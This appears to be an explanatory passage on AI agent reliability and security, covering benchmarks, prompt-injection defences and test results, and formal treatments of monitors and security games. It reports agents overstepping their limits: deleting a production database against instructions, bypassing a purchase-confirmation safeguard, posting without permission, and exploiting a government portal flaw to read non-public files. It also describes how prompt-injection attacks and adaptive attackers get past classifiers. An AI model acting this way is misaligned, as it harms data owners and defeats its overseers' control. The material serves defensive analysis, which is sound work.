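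In March 2026 Sierra released a harder test, τ-Knowledge, in which the agent has to find some of what it needs in a knowledge base. In one task it also has to reject a later claim by the customer that contradicts the policy. Doing the steps in the wrong order leaves the database in the wrong state. The best model at launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks on the first attempt and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. Scores have changed since then. When Sierra gave the agent the relevant documents directly, the best first-attempt score was still only about 40%, so searching was just part of the difficulty.

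Many companies keep their rules this way, spread over documents that staff look up when needed. A score of 80% on tasks where the agent is given a short policy is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do with a real company's handbook.

### Has reliability improved as models have?

Reliability has improved, but by less than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after the 2025 review, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files. They ran every task five times. Overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

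Their overall score combines whether repeated runs agree, whether the agent copes with altered conditions, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. To measure agreement on outcomes, they give each task the score (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and average over tasks. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The measure deliberately excludes accuracy, so an agent that failed every run of every task would score 1.

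Outcome agreement was low for all the models. Random sampling explains only part of this, because results still differed between runs when Rabanser and colleagues turned sampling off in the models that allowed it. They attributed the remaining differences to causes such as tiny rounding differences that vary with the load on the model provider's servers. Runs of the same task also tended to use similar kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model knows more ways to do a task.

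Rewording requests hurt performance more than making tool calls fail. Some models that handled failed calls well did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The newest models were modestly better at handling reworded requests. An agent that passes a company's tests with one wording of a request may still fail with another.

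An agent's stated confidence is useful if a company wants the agent to refer doubtful cases to staff. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to how often they are right. But calibration alone does not help to find the errors. An agent that is right on 80% of invoices and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, yet staff cannot tell from its confidence which invoices to check. Models' ability to tell their successes from their failures generally improved on the airline tasks but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

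Rabanser and colleagues also had a language model check the transcripts of the airline tasks for broken rules. The most recent leading models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. In every model, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. This matters for the invoice agent, but 26 tasks about flights are weak evidence about invoices, and the model that judged the transcripts can make mistakes.

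How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how a company uses its output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may be a good assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when it works alone.

### A deleted database and a forum post

In 2025 a coding assistant made by Replit deleted a live production database, even though its instructions forbade this. Rabanser and colleagues list the incident among several cases in which capable agents failed after release. The model did not follow its instructions, and no access restriction prevented it from deleting the database.

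The list also includes an unauthorised purchase by Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, which bypassed a safeguard requiring the user's confirmation.

ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that in 2026 an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted a reply without permission. When an employee followed its advice, large amounts of company data became visible for more than two hours to engineers who were not entitled to see it. The agent itself never touched the data. Meta classed the incident as "Sev 1", its second-highest level of severity.

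The model made two errors here. It posted the reply, which was outside its authorised task, and it gave wrong advice. Two separate safeguards were also missing, a requirement that the colleague approve the post and a check to stop the employee's change from opening the data to people without the right to see it. A person acting on bad advice from a human colleague could have caused the same exposure.

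Meta confirmed the incident but told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled". ITPro says the exposed material included sensitive user data. Both can be true if unauthorized employees could access the data but none misused it, though it is unclear from Meta's statement whether anyone viewed it.

The case also shows a gap in the usual practice of assessing an agent by its tools. This agent's tools let it do no more than post on a forum, which looks harmless. The damage came through an employee with much greater access who trusted the post. For the same reason, human approval is a weak safeguard if the approver relies on the agent's own explanation.

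### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model it did not plan to release. One task was to find how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's statement, explains that the company's models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics.

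The model had difficulty finding the figure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. A flaw in the portal let anyone run instructions on the server through its public reporting page without logging in. The agent found the flaw and used it to read internal program files and settings. It also created a small test file on the server.

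The portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims, according to Australian officials quoted in Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. In its first email to Services Australia, on 10 September, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

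The model erred by moving on to non-public files when the public route did not produce an answer. In a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI attributes the activity to models trying to look up answers and taking "actions we did not intend", rather than to an attacker. Both here and in the hypothetical subscription renewal, the action would help with the task but nobody had authorised it.

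Several barriers were missing. OpenAI ran the model without the full safeguards of its public products, and it tightened network restrictions and monitoring only afterwards. Services Australia had a server that accepted commands from strangers, so a human intruder could have exploited it too. Its systems also failed to detect the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why.

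Nobody noticed the incident for almost two months. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of past runs, but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email a day and a half later.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepts that the access was unauthorised and apologises for the incident and its response. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in a way they should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he gave the example of another hack, which OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about within 48 hours. That is much faster than in June,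 but it also means the new precautions had not prevented another hack.

OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian bodies, and in some of these cases it is less clear what the agents were allowed to do. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and settings from a reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this was meant to be public. The New South Wales crime statistics bureau has a public map that supplies credentials to any visitor's browser, and the model obtained configuration details and logs through it. An instruction to use only public information does not specify whether an agent may use a key that a public website provides.

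These were training runs with an unreleased model, so they don't show how often a company's own agents overstep. ITPro cites a survey by SailPoint in which 39% of respondents said agents had accessed systems without authorisation, and 33% said agents had accessed inappropriate data. SailPoint sells software for controlling such access, and the figures count respondents who reported the problem, not how often it happened.

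Even a very low failure rate matters when an agent runs often enough. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and a failure that occurs once in a million runs would occur about 1,000 times in a billion. An invoice agent that overstepped once in 10,000 invoices would do so about five times a year if it handled 50,000 invoices annually. A trial on 300 invoices would most likely show no problem.

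## How far can a better-trained model solve the problem?

Better training has made agents much harder to hijack and less likely to overstep, but no developer has shown that it can rule out either failure. In standard tests, the best models of 2026 resist nearly all known attacks, but they do much worse against an attacker who has practised on the test.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. The company's instructions usually rank highest, followed by the user's. Text that arrives through tools, such as an email or a web page, counts as information and carries no authority. In training, the model gets many examples in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one, and the developer rewards outputs that follow the higher-ranked source. For example, if the company tells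 the invoice agent to check every purchase order and a supplier's email tells it to skip the check, the developer rewards a request to look up the order.

The model needs the source of each piece of text, so the harness has to mark it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions one such technique, Microsoft's spotlighting, which sets untrusted input apart from the rest of the context. But the marks are only more text, and the model can still get the ranking wrong. It may follow a planted instruction that looks like part of the task, or ignore something useful, such as a supplier's note that today's invoice replaces an earlier one.

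In adversarial training, the developer collects attacks that fool the model, trains the model to resist them, and then looks for new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker for this purpose, trained through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing with each other. OpenAI also trains its models to keep completing legitimate tasks, because a model that rejected every unusual email would be secure but of little use. However, a model that resists the attacks used in training may still fail against a new kind of attack.

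### Classifiers around the model

A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that sorts text into categories such as "suspicious" and "harmless". Engineers can use one to check the input to the agent's model or its output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports how the company tested the model, describes both uses. Classifiers that Anthropic calls probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Another classifier examines the tool calls that the model proposes and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic calls the combination "auto mode".

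Anthropic points out that an attack has to get past both layers. How much the second layer adds depends on whether the two miss the same attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks, 1% get through when the misses are independent, and 10% when both layers miss the same ones. A false invoice that looks like routine business and leads to a normal-looking payment could well get past both.

Classifiers also raise false alarms, which can outnumber the correct ones when attacks are rare. Suppose the invoice agent reads 50,000 emails a year, of which 10 are malicious, and a classifier catches 90% of the malicious ones but also flags 0.5% of the honest ones. The accounts staff would get about 259 alerts a year, of which only nine would be correct. After a few months, they may start approving flagged emails without reading them closely.

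Filters have a further difficulty with agents. Chu argues that they suit a model that takes one input and gives one output, whereas an agent can do harm through a combination of actions that are each permitted. Looking up Harlow Paper's prices is a normal step, and so is emailing another paper merchant, but the second action can leak what the agent learned from the first. A classifier that examines one call at a time may see nothing wrong with either. (There is also a mathematical proof that filters have limits, which the next section covers.)

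### How AgentDojo scores an agent

A test of these defences has to measure usefulness as well as security, since an agent that did nothing would never fall for an attack. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, measures both. It simulates a bank, a travel-booking service, the messaging service Slack and an office suite with email and a calendar. The agent gets 97 ordinary tasks across these settings, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file.

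Each setting also has a list of attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Testers plant an instruction to pursue one of these goals in something the agent will read while doing its task, which in this example could be the bill. Pairing the tasks with the goals gives 629 test cases. After each run, a program inspects the simulated bank account or mailbox to see whether the agent did its task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. This produces three scores:

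- Utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without doing what the attacker wanted.
- Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent that stops work whenever it reads something suspicious will have a low attack success rate, but its utility under attack will also be low. Anyone could then delay the invoice agent's payments by sending it strange emails. Researchers also use AgentDojo to test systems that track where data came from. A later section discusses these systems.

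### Results from 2026

Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that its models had reached the top of most public benchmarks for prompt injection, so developers have moved to harder ones. Several now use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. Gray Swan built it with British and American government institutes and with model developers. The version in Anthropic's September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. The attackers' goals include stealing or deleting data and triggering unintended payments.

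The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Anthropic published the figures for the Claude and Gemini models. The figures for the GPT models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and are based on a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks.

| Model | Safeguards during the test | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | None specific to prompt injection | 1.0% |
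| Claude Opus 5 | None specific to prompt injection | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | On | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Whatever the public service includes | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | 27.0% |

The attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of single attempts. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 4.1% of cases when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code, and 0.0% when it used tools. The invoice agent uses tools, so it belongs to the safest group as long as it has no browser.

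These results are a large improvement on earlier models. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of agents that use a web browser, attackers who got ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, the figure was 3.7%, and no attack succeeded with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls this "a big deal", given OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. However, a fixed collection of attacks cannot measure what someone could achieve by practising against auto mode itself. The September version of the test again found no successes against Opus 5, but its attacks came from work on an older model, Opus 4.7.

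Gray Swan has since begun publishing its own results. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download it and run it on their own servers. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones, so a company that hosts one can't assume it has the same protection as the leading closed models. Gray Swan says it funds these tests itself and controls the findings, although it also develops benchmarks with Nvidia and supplies tests to the developers it rates.

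Training has also reduced overstepping. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, where every task could still be done safely. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and GPT-6 Astra in 6.8%. When the models had written rules about when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. OpenAI made these tests difficult on purpose, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower. Even so, 4.3% is too high for a company to rely on the model as the only check on payments.

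### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

Developers can train a model against the kinds of attack in a fixed test set, and if the test itself leaks into the training data, the model may score well without having become more secure in general. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. Even a private set, however, contains only attacks that somebody had thought of when it was made.

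Updating the set of attacks can change the result considerably. In July, Opus 5 had a 2.0% chance of falling to one of 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, with nine more scenarios and several hundred more attacks, that chance was 4.8%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose from 20.0% to 27.0%. The testing conditions also changed somewhat, so the new attacks may not account for the whole difference. A fixed set can also be unfair to models that competitors attacked directly. These models tend to do worse on it because people tailored the attacks to them, and Anthropic leaves them out of its comparison.

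Defences that did well on fixed tests have often failed when researchers let attackers adapt to them. Anthropic's September card shows how much an attack's success depends on the attacker. Gray Swan ran two versions of an automated attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. It had trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning switched on.

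| Model | Older attacker | Older attacker, probes on | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Anthropic reasonably considers this test much harder than real life. The attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a criminal usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent, and someone might notice 200 attempts. But the test shows that the attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. The rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% although neither the model nor the scenarios had changed.

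The high figures for Fable 5.1 come from successful attacks on an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic uses a separate classifier to screen for dangerous cybersecurity requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. In the test with the newer attacker, the classifier passed on about 64% of requests, and none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This may mean that Fable 5.1 is very robust, but the classifier determined which requests the model answered, and those may have contained the easier attacks. Either way, the safeguard against dangerous cybersecurity requests made the attacks in this test more likely to succeed. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

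### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

Suppose each attack on the invoice agent has a chance p = 1% of succeeding, independently of the others. By the formula for pass@k, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. An attacker has an even chance after 69 attempts. Reducing p to 0.1% lowers the chance over 500 attempts to 39%, but an attacker can bring it back to 99% by sending ten times as many emails, which costs almost nothing.

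Real attempts are usually not independent. An attack that failed once will often fail again for the same reason, so the chance of success grows more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan test, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

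The July tests of Opus 5 operating a computer give a more extreme example. Without safeguards, 0.54% of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded, with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. If every attempt had independently had the same chance of success, the attacker should have broken into about nine scenarios. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes were in a single scenario, a success rate of 7.5% there. A company whose agent resembled that scenario would be in serious trouble, while the others could have withstood many more attempts without harm. A company cannot tell from the average which group it is in.

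Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker, who may learn from each failure and so have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. A calculation based on the first attempt would then underestimate the risk.

Limiting the rate of attempts helps mainly by buying time. If the company accepts ten emails a month from any one sender, an attacker with a 1% chance per email has about a 10% chance of succeeding in the first month. They would need about four years to send 500, or a lot of email addresses. The limit is much more useful if somebody notices the failed attempts and blocks the attacker. Suppose the company detects each failed attempt with probability d, and that blocking works. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then

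p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 1%, this is about 9% if d = 10% and about 2% if d = 50%, no matter how many times the attacker tries. A classifier that alerts staff can therefore be more useful than you would expect from its catch rate. But limiting repeated attempts doesn't stop an attack that works the first time, and an attacker can also send one email to each of a thousand companies instead of a thousand emails to one.

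### Can security rest on a component that sometimes fails?

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that better training cannot solve the problem if security means a guarantee. They compare a model in the trusted computing base with the no-execute bit, a chip feature that marks an area of memory as data so that the processor never runs it as a program. Other protections rely on the bit always working. If it sometimes failed, attackers would repeat their attempts until it did, and nothing that relied on it would be safe.

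Christodorescu and colleagues note that engineers can sometimes prove that a conventional component always enforces a rule, but nobody can do this for a large language model. They add that because a model converts text into long lists of numbers that can vary almost continuously, attackers can search efficiently for text that looks harmless but leads to a forbidden action. They think provable defences built on such a model may be impossible, and recommend checking its decisions against outside information that doesn't depend on its judgement.

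Randomness is the less important part of this argument. Encryption also relies on probability, since an attacker could guess the key, but the chance of guessing a well-chosen key is known and negligible, and clever wording doesn't improve it. With a language model, nobody knows the chance of failure against the next attacker. Switching off random sampling would not help much, because an attack email that worked once would then work every time.

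The reply is that companies already rely on employees, who sometimes fail. Accounts clerks fall for false invoices, but few companies would stop paying suppliers for that reason. They use payment limits, second signatures and insurance instead. On this view, an agent needs a low failure rate and a limit on the damage from each failure, but not a mathematical guarantee.

This is a good argument, but an agent differs from a clerk in important ways. Thousands of companies may use the same model and share its weaknesses, whereas clerks differ from each other. An attacker can buy access to that model and practise attacks on it in private, which nobody can do with a particular clerk. A clerk who has nearly fallen for a fraud will probably be more careful afterwards, but an agent starts each run without that experience unless its harness saves a record of it.

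Relying on a better-trained model works best for actions that can do only limited, mostly reversible harm, such as sorting tickets, drafting replies for someone to send, or paying a known supplier against an open order. Suppose ten malicious invoices a year reach the agent, each has a 1% chance of succeeding, and the payment system limits the loss to $5,000 per invoice. The expected loss is $500 a year, which may be less than the agent saves. If a better attacker raised the success rate to 90%, the expected loss would rise to $45,000, but the payment limit would still cap the total loss from those ten invoices at $50,000, however skilled the attacker is.

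The case for a guarantee is stronger when one successful attack can do lasting or unlimited harm. If the agent can change a supplier's bank details, one malicious email could divert every later payment to that supplier. Disclosing confidential prices or deleting records that have no backup can also do lasting harm. A check outside the model should decide whether to allow these actions, even if the model is very good.

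Better training helps most with decisions that are hard to check from outside the model. Software can verify that an invoice matches an order, but it can't easily check whether a supplier's explanation for a late delivery is believable or whether a summary of a long dispute is fair. For those decisions, the company has to rely on the model's judgement or a person's.

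## How can an agent and its security be defined mathematically?

Mathematically, an agent is a loop that passes messages between a planner, a language model and a set of tools. Its security is a condition on the loop's possible runs. With exact definitions of both, researchers can prove that software can enforce some rules on an agent and that no software of a given kind can enforce others.

### The planning loop

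*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) divides an agent into a planner, which chooses the next action, and a planning loop, which carries it out. The planner receives one message at a time: a user's request, a tool call that the model has proposed, a tool's result, or a plain-text answer. It keeps a state, usually the conversation so far. After each message, it updates the state and returns one of three actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish with an answer.

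```
function loop(state, data, message):
    state, action = planner(state, message)
    if action is Query(history, tools):
        return loop(state, data, model(history, tools))
    if action is MakeCall(tool, arguments):
        data, result = tool(data, arguments)
        return loop(state, data, result)
    if action is Finish(answer):
        return answer
```

Here `data` stands for everything the tools can read or change, such as the mailbox, the purchase orders and the bank account. A tool is a function that takes the data and some arguments and returns a new version of the data together with a text result. The model is a function from a list of messages and tools to either a tool call or an answer. (This leaves out the random sampling in real models.)

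The simplest planner adds every message to the conversation. It queries the model after a message from the user or a tool, makes any tool call the model proposes, and finishes when the model gives an answer. For the Harlow Paper invoice, such a planner returns five queries, four tool calls and one finish. Without the queries, the run looks like this:

```
MakeCall read_newest_email()
MakeCall look_up_order("PO-4471")
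MakeCall look_up_supplier("Harlow Paper")
MakeCall pay_invoice("Harlow Paper", 1840.00, "PO-4471")
Finish   "Paid Harlow Paper $1,840 against PO-4471."
```

A policy is a rule about which actions an agent may take and when. A policy engine, which is software outside the language model, checks each proposed action against the policy before the loop carries it out. The natural place for this check is the line of the loop that runs a tool, because only that line changes the company's data. But a policy engine that examined only tool calls would have missed the Microsoft 365 Copilot leak, in which data escaped through an image link in the final answer. In this formal model, that leak happened at `Finish`.

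The loop also omits any changes to the data between tool calls. In a real company, a colleague might cancel order PO-4471 after the agent has looked it up and before it pays.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues define a task by a user's request, a list of tools and a set D of starting situations, meaning the states the company's data might be in. For each situation d there is a set S(d) of action sequences that would solve the task. A task is data-independent if a single sequence solves it in every situation, so that the sets have at least one member in common:

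⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

A task is data-dependent if the right action depends on the data the agent reads. Paying the landlord a fixed rent of $3,000 is data-independent, because the same payment is right whatever the mailbox contains. Handling the newest invoice is data-dependent, because the agent should pay it if it matches its order but pass it to the accounts staff if six boxes are missing.

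This matters for security because an agent with a data-independent task can choose all its tool calls before it reads any outside text, and then no email can change them. Costa and colleagues describe a planner that stores tool results in variables and shows the model only the variables' names. Unless the planner can read the variables' contents, it can solve only data-independent tasks. Most of the invoice agent's work is data-dependent, so suppliers' emails have to influence what it does.

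Whether a task is data-independent depends on D, and a company can sometimes make D smaller. Suppose a supplier charges the same amount every month and a person approves each of its invoices before the agent starts. Paying this month's invoice is then data-independent, although paying invoices in general isn't.

Costa and colleagues say that a planner realises a task, under a given model, if its run solves the task in every situation in D. This is much stricter than requiring a high average score on a benchmark, because the planner fails if the agent pays the wrong amount in even one situation.

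### Traces and specifications

A trace is the ordered record of an agent's actions and observations in one run, and a specification is a precise statement of which traces are acceptable. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) propose treating a run as a log of events. Whoever writes the specification chooses which events to log and states conditions on the log in a formal logic. A formal logic is useful because programs can reason about conditions written in it. Logics differ in how much work this reasoning takes and how easily rules can be combined.

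The table adapts five of Barke and Murali's examples to the invoice agent.

| Subject | Specification | Suitable logic |
|---|---|---|
| Order of actions | The agent never pays against an order before looking that order up | Linear temporal logic |
| Permissions of sub-agents | A sub-agent starts with no permission that its parent lacks | Permission logic |
| Information flow | No email to an outsider contains anything derived from the confidential price list | Information-flow types or logic |
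| Budget | Payments in one run never total more than $20,000 | Trace logic with arithmetic |
| Probability | The chance that a run pays an unknown account is at most one in a million | Probabilistic temporal logic |

Linear temporal logic adds symbols for ideas such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The rule about order is

¬pay(o) W lookup(o)

where ¬ means "not" and W means "until, or forever if that never happens". The agent may not pay against order o until it has looked o up, and if it never looks o up, it may never pay. Two traces can contain exactly the same events and differ only in their order, and one will satisfy the rule while the other breaks it.

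In the ServiceNow attack, an agent that could only read and summarise tickets recruited one that could edit records. The rule about sub-agents would have stopped this attack if it had also covered agents recruited from the same team.

The rule about probability differs from the others because it concerns all possible runs together. A single payment to an unknown account, or a thousand runs without one, is not enough to tell whether the chance of such a payment is above or below one in a million.

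Turning a real run into a log can be difficult, because when the log records an event can determine whether the run breaks a rule. Suppose an agent must lock a purchase order before working on it, and nobody may lock an order twice without unlocking it in between. The invoice agent locks PO-4471 and hands the payment to a sub-agent, which must also lock the order. If the log records the parent's unlocking before the sub-agent starts, the run is acceptable. If it records the unlocking after the sub-agent has finished, the log contains two locks with no unlocking between them, and the run breaks the rule. Barke and Murali use a similar example to argue that engineers should define the translation from run to log as carefully as the rule itself.

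Some specifications also use terms that have no exact test. Barke and Murali give the example of "rotten food" for a cooking agent, and an equivalent for invoices would be "a believable explanation for the delay". A language model can evaluate whether such terms apply, but Barke and Murali describe predicates of this kind as "cheap to evaluate but difficult to trust". A proof that the agent only accepts believable explanations would then depend on which explanations a model classifies as believable.

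### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor is software that watches a program's steps and halts the program if the next step would break a rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved that a monitor which does nothing else can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a specification that something bad never happens, so that any violation shows at a definite point in the trace. His argument starts from what a monitor cannot know:

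- It sees one run, so the rule has to judge each trace by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- It cannot see the future, and the run might end at any moment. It therefore has to halt a run whose trace so far is unacceptable, even if a later step would have put things right.
- It has to halt the run after finitely many steps, so every unacceptable trace must become unacceptable at some definite step.

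Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties. Let P be the set of acceptable traces and s[..i] the first i steps of a trace s. Then for every s outside P, there is some i such that every continuation of s[..i] is also outside P, so nothing the agent does after step i can make the trace acceptable.

Schneider's own example is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. For the invoice agent, a similar monitor might forbid email after the agent has opened the price list, and it needs to remember only one fact:

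```
opened = false
before open_price_list:  opened = true
before send_email:       if opened, halt
```

The rules in the table about order, sub-agents and budgets are also safety properties. But many things a company wants from an agent are not, such as that it eventually pays every valid invoice. However long an invoice has waited, the agent could still pay it tomorrow, so a monitor can never detect a violation. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until it has delivered, but cannot make the seller deliver.

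All-or-nothing payment fails for a different reason. Suppose an invoice covers two purchase orders, and the agent must pay both parts or neither. After the first payment the trace is unacceptable, and only the second payment can repair it. A monitor that halted the run then would cause the half-finished change it was meant to prevent. Engineers can avoid the problem by giving the agent a single tool that makes both payments. Other researchers have since proved that monitors that can also hold back and insert actions can enforce some specifications that are not safety properties. Such a monitor could hold the first payment until the agent requested the second, and then release both.

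A monitor cannot enforce information flow policies exactly either. Whether an email reveals the price list depends on what the agent would have written if the prices had been different, and the monitor has access only to the actual run. Schneider points out that a monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that prevents leaks but also blocks some harmless behaviour. The ban on email after opening the price list is such a rule, and it stops the agent from sending even a thank-you note. Labels that record where data came from allow less strict rules.

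A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. "No invoice waits longer than 30 days" is a safety property because a violation can be detected on day 31, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) refine Schneider's result by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time.

A monitor can block an action without halting the agent. In an example from Barke and Murali, a shop's agent tries to refund $127 although the customer hasn't returned the goods. The monitor blocks the refund, and the agent changes its plan and asks for confirmation of the return. This is more useful than halting, but Schneider shows that letting a monitor report a violation instead of halting doesn't enlarge the set of rules it can enforce.

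His result also describes how monitors combine. If one monitor guards the payment system and another guards the mail server, together they enforce both sets of rules, so engineers can write and check each separately. Each monitor must see every relevant step (complete mediation again), be able to stop it, and be safe from tampering by the agent.

### A game between an attacker and an agent

A specification describes acceptable runs but doesn't measure how often a determined attacker can cause an unacceptable one. Cryptographers measure this with a security game, which defines exactly what an imaginary attacker can do and what it must achieve to win. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Durak and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to AI systems, including agents.

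The definition starts with a predicate φ, a function that returns true or false. Its inputs are a request, the accompanying text (such as a supplier's email) and the system's result, and it returns true if the result is correct, useful and harmless. A system is p-complete if φ is true with probability at least p when there is no attacker.

In the game, the developer trains the model, the attacker chooses a request and the accompanying text, and the system produces a result. The attacker wins if φ is false. Depending on the version of the game, the attacker may also have some of these powers:

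- querying the model freely, as anyone can who buys access to it
- seeing the model's internal numbers, as anyone can with an open-weight model
- tampering with the training data

Letting the attacker choose the request is a pessimistic assumption for the invoice agent, because suppliers write the emails but the company writes the instructions. Villa and colleagues exclude trivial wins, such as training the model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

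Even without an attacker the system fails with probability up to 1 − p, so they subtract this from the attacker's success rate to get the attacker's advantage:

advantage = (failure rate under attack) − (1 − p)

If the invoice agent has p = 0.95 and fails 30% of the time under attack, the attacker's advantage is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. A system is secure to level ε if no efficient attacker with the stated powers has an advantage above ε.

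The single predicate φ covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, because it is false if the result leaks a secret, pays the wrong amount or never arrives. An agent also can't appear secure by doing nothing, because a useless result makes φ false and lowers p.

The phrase "no attacker" is misleading, however. A p-complete system must succeed with probability p for every efficient way of choosing the request and the text, including supplying the same malicious email every time. Villa and colleagues note that their completeness game is the security game with an attacker who can supply text but has no access to the model. A 95% success rate on ordinary invoices therefore doesn't establish p = 0.95 in their sense. To compare ordinary work with work under attack, a company would do better to measure the system's success rate on a sample of its own invoices and use that figure for p in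 the formula.

Definitions like these can also show that two goals conflict, such as privacy and accuracy. Villa and colleagues consider a very strict form of privacy for training data, in which an attacker who sees the trained model can hardly tell which of two versions of a single training example the developer used. Suppose the attacker guesses correctly with probability at most 1/2 + ε, and the developer trains a classifier on n pictures of cats and dogs. Swapping the label on one picture barely changes the classifier. But after n swaps every label is reversed, and a good classifier would have to give the opposite answers. They conclude that the classifier is right with probability at most 1/2 + nε. With 1,000 pictures and ε = 0.0001, that is at most 60% of the time. With ε = 0.001 the bound is 1.5, which rules out nothing, so the bound shows a conflict only when the privacy is extremely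 strict.

### A model that proposes and a model that checks

Villa and colleagues also use the game to analyse a common design, in which one AI system proposes a result and another accepts or rejects it. They call the proposer "creative" and the checker "boring". The proposer is responsible for being helpful and the checker for preventing harm. If the checker rejects a proposal, the user gets an empty result.

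Their theorem states that the pair is complete and secure if each part is complete and secure at its own job. Since a failure of either part can spoil the result, the failure rates add up. If the proposer is p₁-complete and the checker p₂-complete, the pair is p-complete with

p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

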